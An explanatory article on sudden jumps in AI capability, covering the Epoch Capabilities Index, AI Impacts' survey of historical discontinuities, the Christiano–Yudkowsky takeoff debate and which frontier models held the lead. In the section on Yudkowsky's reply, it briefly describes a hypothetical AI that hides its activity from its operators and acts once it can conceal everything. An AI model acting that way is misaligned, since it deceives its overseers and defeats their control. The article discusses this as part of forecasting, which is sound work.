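# Sudden jumps in AI capability: competition between laboratories and automated AI research

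## What counts as a jump in AI capability

A jump in AI capability, or discontinuity, is an advance that delivers at once what would have taken a long time at the earlier rate of progress. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, and release new ones every few months, most of them somewhat better than their predecessors. After a large jump, one company would have AI abilities that its rivals lacked and that governments and the public had never seen in a weaker form. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, connects large jumps with two outcomes: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and a single deployment of AI mattering more than any other. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of a human mind.

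Two claims about jumps are in dispute. The first is that competition makes large jumps less likely. Several companies pursue the same advances, release often and catch up quickly, so somebody usually takes the intermediate steps before anybody can take them all at once. AI Impacts adds that when people expect an advance to bring outsized gains, they put effort into reaching it until that effort offsets much of the gain. The second claim is that automated AI research, in which AI systems take over work from human researchers and engineers, could bring large jumps back. Each better system would help to build the next, and a company with a faster feedback loop than its rivals could make progress in months that takes them years. As AI Impacts notes, such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would come only a little faster than the one before. A fast enough loop would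 still look much like a discontinuity to people outside the company.

### Steps and slopes

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate would have produced the same improvement. For example, one advance in computer chess in 2007 equaled a bit over five years of earlier progress. Months are a more convenient unit for frontier models.

AI Impacts excludes cases in which a measure rises from zero, because even the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters. The exclusion matters in AI because models of different ability can all score zero on many tests. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, although GPT-2 was far more capable. When a later model first scores above zero, the test doesn't show the progress that led up to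 it.

Suppose capability follows a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*, with *t* in years. A step change is a one-time rise in *a*, after which progress resumes at the old pace and the field stays a fixed number of months ahead of its old schedule. A slope change is a lasting rise in *b*, the rate of progress, so the lead keeps growing. If *b* doubles, the field is one year ahead of schedule after one year and two years ahead after two, even if no single release looks remarkable. The argument from competition is mainly about steps. Automated research would first raise the slope, and the result would resemble a step only if the pace rose very steeply, or if one company withheld its progress for a while and then released it all at once.

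### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

To measure either kind of change, one needs a scale on which models from different years can stand side by side. Single tests, or benchmarks, serve badly, because good models soon score near 100% and the test no longer separates them. The research institute Epoch AI therefore publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which condenses the results of many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method and tried it on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It resembles item response theory, the statistics with which examiners compare students who sat different exams. The central formula is

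$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer estimates all three together from the overlaps between models and benchmarks, so nobody has to decide beforehand which benchmarks are hard.

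A leap on one benchmark is weak evidence of a jump in capability, because the same gain in capability can raise scores more on a benchmark with a steeper slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

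The scale's zero and unit have to be chosen, because the scores do not determine them. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues tied their scale to an easy benchmark, WinoGrande. On that scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 is at 1.81 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 is at 2.65. On the public index, the same two models are fixed at 130 and 150 by definition. Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and may revisit these fixed points. These choices do not affect the measurement of jumps, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which of two days warmed up more.

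The choice of an S-shaped (logistic) curve matters more. On a logistic curve, a rise from 85% to 95% on a benchmark counts for three times as much capability as a rise from 50% to 60%, whereas on a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% the two rises count the same. When Ho and colleagues tried both, the logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variance in the scores and the straight line for 86.8%, and the two predicted scores held back from the fit about equally well. The spacing of models along the vertical axis therefore depends partly on which curve the modeller chooses.

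The index also changes over time. Epoch AI refits it to all the data as results come in, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested the model. Epoch AI added seven benchmarks at once in the summer of 2026, according to its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a switch on 4 November 2026 to a Bayesian statistical model with better-justified error bars.

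### From points to months

Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI obtained that figure from the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release between then and June 2026. Suppose a new model lands 7 points above the line. The line needs 7/14 of a year to climb that far, so the model is six months early:

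$$\text{months early} = 12 \times \frac{\text{points above the trend}}{\text{points per year}}$$

Both numbers in the fraction depend on the models and dates used to draw the line. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* divides the record at April 2024 instead, and reports gains of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it. Models that do not reason at length, from OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025), improved by 6 points a year. A straight line from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) ignores the break and rises by about 11 points a year.

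| Trend | Points a year | Value of 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| After April 2024 | 15 | 5.6 months |
| Record-setting reasoning models | 14 | 6 months |
| GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, one line | 11 | 7.5 months |
| Before April 2024 | 8 | 10.5 months |
| Record-setting non-reasoning models | 6 | 14 months |

The table holds the 7 points constant, but the lines also differ in height, so a model can be early by one line and late by another. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, which was about four months early by the non-reasoning line (135.6 on its release day) and five months late by the reasoning line (143.8 on the same day).

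The same two lines are a real example of a step and a slope change occurring together. They were 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate, and 8.3 points apart by the end of February 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. It also varied the choice of models, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. On three of the four measures, two separate lines did best, with a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several smoothly steepening curves did nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data how much of the change was a step.

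They don't settle its date either. Ho and colleagues used a computer to locate the break and got April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. The slope was 1.95 times as steep after the break. In tests on artificial data with moderate noise, their detector picked up a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. On data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

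Small jumps can't be distinguished from the ordinary scatter of models around the trend. Epoch AI's reasoning line, extended to 3 December 2026, gives an ECI of 168.8, and the 90% range for the next record-setting model runs from 165.2 to 175.0. A model would have to score about 6 points above the line, or arrive five months early, to exceed that range. Jumps are even harder to recognise when benchmarks run out of hard questions. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates this effect for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In its simplified model, a score of 50% determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points, or three and a half months of progress at the current pace.

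### Jumps, leads and what companies hold back

The size of a jump is easy to confuse with the length of a lead, which is how long one model stays ahead of all others on a given measure. A model that arrives six months ahead of trend can lose first place within weeks if a rival has something similar nearly ready. A lead can also last a year without any jump, if the leading model is on trend and nobody releases a better one.

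A follower's calendar lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Its capability gap is the number of index points by which it trails the leader on a given day. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on the ECI on its release in July 2026. The first model above that level, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, had come out in March, so the calendar lag was a little over four months. The highest-scoring model in July was Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, so the capability gap was about 5 points. If the whole field sped up to 28 points a year and Moonshot stayed four months behind, the lag would be the same but the gap would double. Observers of the same race could therefore report that followers are "keeping up" or "falling behind", depending on which measure they use.

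Public scores also miss models that a company has not released. Outside evaluators could not test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 because the company did not make it public. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even the public Claude Fable 5 was hard to measure. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handled roughly 8% of tasks in its place under Anthropic's protective policies. If a company withholds a strong model for half a year before releasing it, steady internal progress will look like a jump to outsiders. They will also miss a real internal jump if the company releases the gain in stages.

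Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI, with hundreds of mostly unpublished benchmarks. A set of third-party notes entitled *Epoch AI* warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Estimates of progress also depend on which models are included. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated a faster pace of progress at Anthropic than the company had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models, according to a summary on the website Globaia.

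### Time horizon and effective compute

METR measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Globaia reports that the longest horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. However, METR regards figures above 16 hours as less reliable, and the newest models are in that range.

The time horizon and the ECI are closely correlated. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. The score accounted for 85% of the variance. When the ECI came out, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

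Effective compute measures what goes into a model. It is the amount of computation spent on training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If better algorithms let a company reach last year's result with a sixth of the computation, each operation is worth six of last year's. Ho and colleagues express the link to capability as

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where *F* is the number of training operations, *k* the benefit of using more of them, and *b* the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with a constant recipe and varying size, they estimated *k* at 0.168 on their original scale. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing one by the other and taking the exponential gives a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, but the estimates from the separate families range from no gain to fiftyfold.

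Under the formula, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 0.39 to *C*. The frontier rose by 0.55 a year in the same data, so a company that trained a model with ten times the effective compute its rivals expected would be about eight months ahead of the trend. Using the lowest and highest of the three values of *k* gives estimates of six and ten months.

### The objection about units

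These measures of general capability have no natural units, and nobody has established that a one-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on a scale. Epoch AI holds that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this follows from the index's use of a logistic curve, which the data do not favour over all other curves. Progress that looks like a jump on one scale may therefore look smooth on another.

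The time horizon shows how large the effect can be. If the frontier rises by a steady 14 points a year on the ECI and the horizon doubles every 5 points, a horizon of one hour grows to 7 hours within a year and to about 18 hours six months after that. The 18-hour model is on trend on the ECI, but somebody who plots hours and draws a straight line through the first year would expect only 10 hours by then, and would not expect 18 for another 17 months. This difference comes entirely from the choice of scale. Real measurements also disagree, though by less. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration of 2024 at 90% on the ECI and 40% on METR's time horizon.

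The objection mostly weakens claims about vertical distance, such as the size of a capability gap or whether one advance was twice as large as another. It affects claims about dates much less. If a follower reaches in October the level that the leader reached in June, the leader was four months ahead on any scale that keeps the levels in the same order. A jump can also be measured in months, often by checking when other models reached the same level. For a new release, that date is not yet known, so one has to extend the trend. The result then depends on the shape of the curve, slightly over six months and heavily over several years.

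The ranking of models can also depend on the test. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that Anthropic's models do better on software engineering and worse on mathematics than their general score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would predict. Adding hard coding tests to the index would therefore move them up without any change in the models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, splits capability into separate dimensions. On its measures, frontier models reached the level of a skilled human generalist on agentic work around the summer of 2026, while human experts still led on fluid intelligence.

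A practical check is whether a jump appears on several measures that do not share the same tests. The acceleration of 2024 only partly passes. It appears in the ECI, in METR's time horizon and in an index of mathematics benchmarks, all of which lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify an answer and companies can train on the result. It does not appear in WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, but that test has only about a year of data from before the acceleration, so a break would have been hard to see. Epoch AI ran a different kind of test in November 2026, giving six models real office tasks from its own staff. None of the models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard it expects of an employee.

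## Jumps in past technologies, and the argument about competition

Frontier AI has too short a history to show how often large jumps occur, but older technologies have centuries of records. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from building heights to the speed of transatlantic messages. The group collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress through questions on Facebook and Quora, a public bounty, and image searches for graphs with sudden bends. It then chose measures for which it could find historical data.

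### From records to years of progress

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the rule for converting a new record into years. A researcher first decides whether the trend so far looks linear or exponential and works out its average yearly progress, *r*. The size of the jump, *J*, is the number of years the trend would have needed to reach the new record, minus the years that actually passed:

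$$J = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{old}}}{r} - \Delta t$$

If the old record was 600 units, the trend was two units a year, and a record of 800 came five years later, the jump is 200/2 − 5 = 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a century without progress followed by a century's worth all at once does not count as a jump.

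AI Impacts noted every jump of more than ten years and classed as large those of more than a hundred years. A researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke with a well-defined trend, since a new point can easily fall a century off a line drawn through sparse and noisy data.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* describes a simple case of a sudden jump. Superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. The record temperature had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year and stood at 35 kelvin in 1986. In 1987 a new ceramic reached 93 kelvin, which put the record (93 − 35)/0.41 − 1, or about 140, years ahead of the earlier trend. After the jump, the record also rose faster, by 5.7 kelvin a year.

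The atomic bomb produced a much larger jump. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per kilogram had risen from half that of TNT to about twice, or one doubling every 500 years. The bomb of 1945 was around 4,500 times as powerful per kilogram as TNT, which is 11 further doublings. At the earlier rate, those would have taken more than five thousand years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and estimates the jump at about seven thousand years.

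| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Over 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| Over 10 years, clear break | 20 | 16 |
| Over 100 years, clear break | 14 | 12 |

The 14 jumps in the last row come from ten events, because one event can break several trends. Besides the ceramic and the bomb, the events include the first Egyptian pyramid, two telegraph cables and the first intercontinental missile.

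### How rare are large jumps?

In its essay on AGI, AI Impacts concludes that jumps of more than about ten years are rare on measures that people naturally care about. The finished survey, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), makes them look somewhat less rare. It reports that a trend had a large, clear jump about once in a thousand years on average, but that such jumps supplied 14% of all progress. Katja Grace, who led the work, found jumps more common than she had expected, "though still not that common". She also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be a warning of faster progress to come, although Grace made only a quick check of this.

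The sample is a poor guide to technology in general. AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so it treats the frequency of jumps it found as a loose upper bound. Missing records can also create apparent jumps. Two obscure cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 each look more than a thousand years ahead of their time, perhaps only because nobody has data on the machines that came between. But AI Impacts may also have missed some jumps, because it studied some trends only for short periods.

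The size of a jump also depends on the growth curve it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which made it around 400 years early on an exponential curve. But the size of warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that fits this acceleration the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

The choice of measure also affects how many jumps appear. Sixteen of the trends concern product features that are rarely the main point of the product, such as the size of ships. These trends had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Even the atomic bomb did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, while the same explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost $16,800, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. The comparison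 is rough because the TNT price covers only the explosive.

The survey's most serious limitation for AI is its ten-year threshold. At the current 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, seven times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Nobody's argument about frontier models depends on a jump that large. Only two of the survey's areas are in AI, chess programs and image recognition, and neither had a ten-year jump, though AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped to start the deep learning boom, was a few years ahead of a very short trend. A model a few years ahead of the trend today would be extraordinary, but the survey would not count it.

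### Christiano's argument for smooth progress

The survey counts jumps but doesn't explain why most trends go so long without one. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, offered an explanation based on people competing for gains. It builds partly on older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts.

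Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make, so somebody will usually make it first. AI slightly weaker than the most powerful kind would already be worth almost as much, economically and militarily, and investors who see it coming will fund it early. Suppose a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have profitably raised half that sum for an AI that could merely transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to the AI before that one. Developers therefore make each gain soon after it becomes possible, which leaves no very large gain for anyone to make all at once.

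The argument is stronger when more people have searched for improvements. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano said that valuable products generally need many components, and that the more people have already searched an area, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot of work. He considers this an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors.

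Christiano also proposed a test. If progress is smooth, world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate, so even the "slow" scenario is very fast by historical standards. It counts as slow because the world would go through a period of strange and visible change before the most powerful systems arrived.

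His argument applies to what people value, not to every technical measure. The atomic bomb fits this reasonably well, since explosive power per kilogram jumped while cost did not clearly improve. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests the same mechanism, in which people search hard for improvements in what they care about most and there are many small ones to find.

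### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay section by section in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that powerful technologies nearly always have weaker precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology will have even 10% of the effect. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

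Yudkowsky's main physical example is the first nuclear reactor, built in a squash court in Chicago. An hour before it became critical, it was almost critical. In a reactor, each neutron produces an average of *k* neutrons in the next generation. If *k* is 0.999, the number of neutrons shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations. If *k* is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Raising *k* by 0.2% therefore turns a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing, and Yudkowsky expects AI that improves AI to have a threshold of this kind. Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky thinks the time between the two could be a month, or even an hour.

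Readers can easily confuse Yudkowsky's analogy with the jump in the power of bombs. Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the analogy concerns a single reactor passing from inert to highly reactive. The seven-thousand-year jump in bomb power comes mostly from nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones, so it lends little direct support to the idea that a threshold in self-improvement exists for AI.

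The history of nuclear weapons is harder to reconcile with Christiano's claim about investment. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, physicists mostly came to think such weapons plausible from about 1939. Within a few years, the United States spent the equivalent of roughly 1% of its 1943 GDP on them. Investors could not have raised spending gradually over the preceding decades because they did not know the technology was possible. Early investment smooths progress only when people can foresee a valuable technology well in advance.

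Some thresholds depend on an AI's surroundings rather than on the technology. Yudkowsky imagines that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators would do nothing suspicious, whereas one able to hide everything might act. Regulation could also keep weaker systems from having much economic effect, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good if approval takes months. He therefore expects no four-year doubling of world output before the most powerful AI arrives, even if the technology improves steadily.

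#### Secrets and simple ideas

Yudkowsky also doubts that many searchers will share the important insights. His example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which shocked specialists. Most of its ingredients probably had precedents, but he thinks only DeepMind knew how to combine them. Christiano allows for such secrets mainly in small fields where an invention is worth little. In a conversation with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI questioned how far this kind of regularity extends. If some untried algorithm could match human scientific reasoning with modest computing power, competition could lead somebody to find it sooner but could not make it weaker.

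AI Impacts considers the related idea that intelligence might rest on one simple algorithm. It answers that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare, so simplicity alone is weak evidence of a coming jump. The 2025 post *Foom and doom 1* defends the idea that intelligence has a fairly simple core. A critic replied there that a 30-page guide could explain much of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to get that far. A simple result can still take many steps to find, and each step can lead to a useful product.

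#### Chimpanzees and humans

The two men disagree most directly about human evolution. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have nearly the same brains as humans but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution did not select for the ability to build things like power stations. He argues that progress tends to be smooth on whatever a process optimises and can be abrupt on everything else. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so he expects them to try to build in general ability as early as possible, even if this is slower or more expensive.

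Yudkowsky replies that evolution still shows that small changes can have very large effects, because a few genes added to a chimpanzee-like animal opened up a huge range of new abilities. That is a good argument that such a change is possible for AI, but it does not show that developers would skip all the weaker versions on the way. Since 2021, companies have sold a long series of general-purpose models that were useful but fell short of people in many respects, which is closer to what Christiano described.

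Yudkowsky could accept all of those models as precursors, because he expects some part of the development to look continuous whatever happens. The two dispute whether *usefulness* rises in proportion to technical progress. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a trend line may well stay straight for another year or two, but that we can't tell from the line how high it must rise before the world changes.

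### How competition could act on jumps

Competition affects jumps by several routes, and they do not all lead in the same direction.

When more firms search for good ideas, those ideas go unused for less time. Suppose one firm has the same chance of finding an idea each month and would take two years on average. Eight such firms searching independently would find it in three months on average. If the idea becomes more valuable as computers improve, finding it sooner produces a smaller jump. The effect is weaker when all eight firms follow the same hunches.

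The record for crossing the Atlantic gives some historical support. From 1841 to 1909, shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner. AI Impacts found only one jump of ten years in that period. It found five jumps of between 19 and 351 years in the era of flight, when people seem to have cared less about the record. The group regards this as weak evidence that attention makes progress smoother. But aircraft were also a new kind of vehicle, which could explain much of the difference.

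Earlier investment works as Christiano describes, by paying for the intermediate versions. Competition can also make firms release models earlier and in smaller steps. Outsiders then see a gradual gain, which would have looked like a single jump if the firms had held it back.

When followers copy the leader, more firms start the next round from the same level, so a firm needs a bigger advance to get far ahead. Copying cannot reduce the jump that the followers are copying. Firms that expect to lose every advantage quickly may also have less reason to fund expensive research.

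The fear of copying encourages secrecy, which makes jumps larger. Rivals cannot build on intermediate results they never see, and a secretive firm can accumulate several advances before it releases any. Rivalry between states can have the same effect. The United States built the atomic bomb in wartime secrecy, and the bomb produced a large jump on a measure that had improved slowly for a thousand years.

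Firms that are behind also have a reason to make large bets that the leader does not have. Suppose a firm trails by six months and the leader will gain another six during the next project. A safe project that gains six months would leave the firm still six months behind. A risky project with a one-in-five chance of gaining 24 months, and otherwise nothing, would gain only 4.8 months on average, but success would put the firm a year ahead.

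Rivals may also push one quality to an extreme at the expense of others. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record known to Grace was about one mile. Its shells were small and it could hit only a target the size of a city, but its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suspects such a gun had been feasible for some time but nobody had thought it worth building.

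### Which field are the competitors in?

The argument from competition depends heavily on which technologies are counted as competitors. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and was 351 years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. Someone who looked only at shipping would have seen decades of keen competition and small gains, and would have had no reason to expect such a jump.

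Aircraft had been improving steadily as well. Between 1903 and 1976, the airspeed record had only one jump of more than ten years. Early aeroplanes could not fly far enough to cross the ocean. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 was about as fast as the record liner of 1909, so with enough range it would have been only six years ahead of ships. By the time aircraft had the range, they were much faster than ships, and the first flight across raised the Atlantic speed record by the whole difference in one day. Several teams were competing for a newspaper's cash prize at the time. The competition decided who crossed first and perhaps when, but it did not narrow the gap in speed between ships and aircraft.

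Grace notes that an observer could have foreseen a similar jump that came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile replaced aircraft as the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and a rocket needs a very high speed to reach another continent at all. The observer would have needed to follow rockets, since the jump was not predictable from the Atlantic record alone.

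The same difficulty arises in AI. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke the trend in Go even though, in Yudkowsky's view, it added little to existing AI technology. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and that heavy investment in "better software" in general does not rule out fast progress in Go. This defence is reasonable, but it limits his argument, because heavy investment in AI in general does not rule out fast progress in an approach that only a few people are pursuing.

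The argument is hard to refute unless the relevant field is chosen in advance. Its defenders can otherwise explain a jump by saying that the field was small and neglected, and smooth progress by saying that it was large and crowded. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky tried to avoid this difficulty by proposing EfficientZero, a system reported to learn Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, as a counterexample. He chose it because DeepMind had already put substantial effort into the same problem. He admitted that he had trouble finding out how many frames DeepMind's MuZero would have needed, so the size of the jump remained uncertain.

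Progress is more likely to look smooth on a broad measure, because even a huge gain in one area is a small part of the whole. Reducing Suffering's *AGI continues default trends* observes that the performance of aircraft once leapt within a short time, while the size of the world economy never has. Similarly, in a plain average of 38 benchmarks, a leap of 50 percentage points on one of them raises the average by only 1.3 points. That leap could still be dangerous if the benchmark measures the ability to break into computers.

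For frontier models, the argument is therefore strongest where several well-funded companies work towards the same general-purpose systems by similar methods. It applies much less to a particular skill or an unusual training method, even inside one of those companies.

### Short leads and large jumps

The length of a lead may not show whether competition shrinks jumps, because a lead can be short after a jump of any size. In 1987 a ceramic raised the superconducting record by 140 years' worth of progress, but a related material broke that record within the same year by reaching 105 kelvin. The *Great Eastern* was several centuries ahead of an exponential trend, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Shipowners had little reason to copy it, since it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss.

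The significance of a short lead depends on how the follower caught up. If a rival was already close to the same result when the leader published, the advance was probably within reach of the whole field, as Christiano would expect. If the rival needed the leader's published work or the model's outputs to get there, the short lead is evidence of fast copying, and the leader may still have made a large jump. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing not only the release dates but also how far the first model stood above the earlier trend and what rival laboratories had in development when it came out.

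## GPT-4, o1 and the shortening of leads

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no model scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus 352 days later. Epoch AI tracked which model was ahead on each day since GPT-4's release, and the next longest leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seventeen models took the lead between GPT-4 and June 2026, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks.

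This record of shorter leads could result from rivals catching up faster, companies releasing models more often, or companies replacing their own best model before anyone else can. The last two would not show that jumps have become smaller.

### Who held first place

Because the record counts models, a company ends its own lead whenever it releases something better. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, OpenAI replaced one of its own models in 8 of the 17 changes at the top. Counting by company gives much longer leads:

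| In first place | From | Days | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
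| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | about 85 | Claude Fable 5 |

From the first reasoning models in September 2024 until Fable 5, OpenAI was ahead on 590 of 635 days, but its leads over rivals grew shorter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 passed o1 after 156 days, Claude Opus 4.5 drew level with GPT-5 after 109 days, and Claude Opus 4.6 drew level with GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days.

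Epoch AI counts a change of leader whenever a model beats the top score, however small the margin. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, although the error range of each score spans several points. If a new model had to win by a full point, GPT-4's lead would grow to 392 days and the number of changes would fall from 17 to 13. OpenAI's o3 (113 days) and GPT-5 (103 days) would both have led for longer than o1. The median lead would rise only to about eight weeks, so near-ties do not explain the overall shortening.

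Refitting the index can also change which model is recorded as leading. In the scores behind the original record, GPT-5.5 Pro was still 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5. By September, Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8 points. If the earlier order had lasted, GPT-5.5 Pro would have led for more than 130 days, the longest lead since GPT-4's.

The public index does not cover models from before 2023, so it cannot show whether GPT-4's year in the lead was unusual for its time. Epoch AI considers an earlier lead of that length unlikely. However, the extended data that Epoch AI used to study the acceleration of 2024 puts GPT-3.5 in first place for the whole year before GPT-4. GPT-3.5's score is very rough, with an error range from 104 to 122.

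The lead kept changing hands in the second half of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Artificial Analysis, and it went to the top of the index. That ended Fable 5's lead after about twelve weeks, unless Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had passed it a few days earlier. By 23 October, Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 level at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. These five models from three companies were within three points of each other, or about two and a half months of progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) puts those two models at the top of the index in November.

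The margins are so thin that which model leads depends on the measure. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164 on the general index, but puts Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Lee's general scores are two to three points lower than the October scores for the same models, which is more than the usual gap between one leader and the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had the two models tied on both of its main indices.

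### How much of the change is arithmetic

Suppose the frontier rises at a steady pace. The average step from one record to the next is then fixed:

$$\text{average step} = \text{points per year} \times \text{average years between records}$$

At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is 1.9 points, 98 days is 3.8 points, and GPT-4's 352 days would be 13.5 points. If companies release models twice as often, each model improves on the last by half as much, even if research continues at the same pace.

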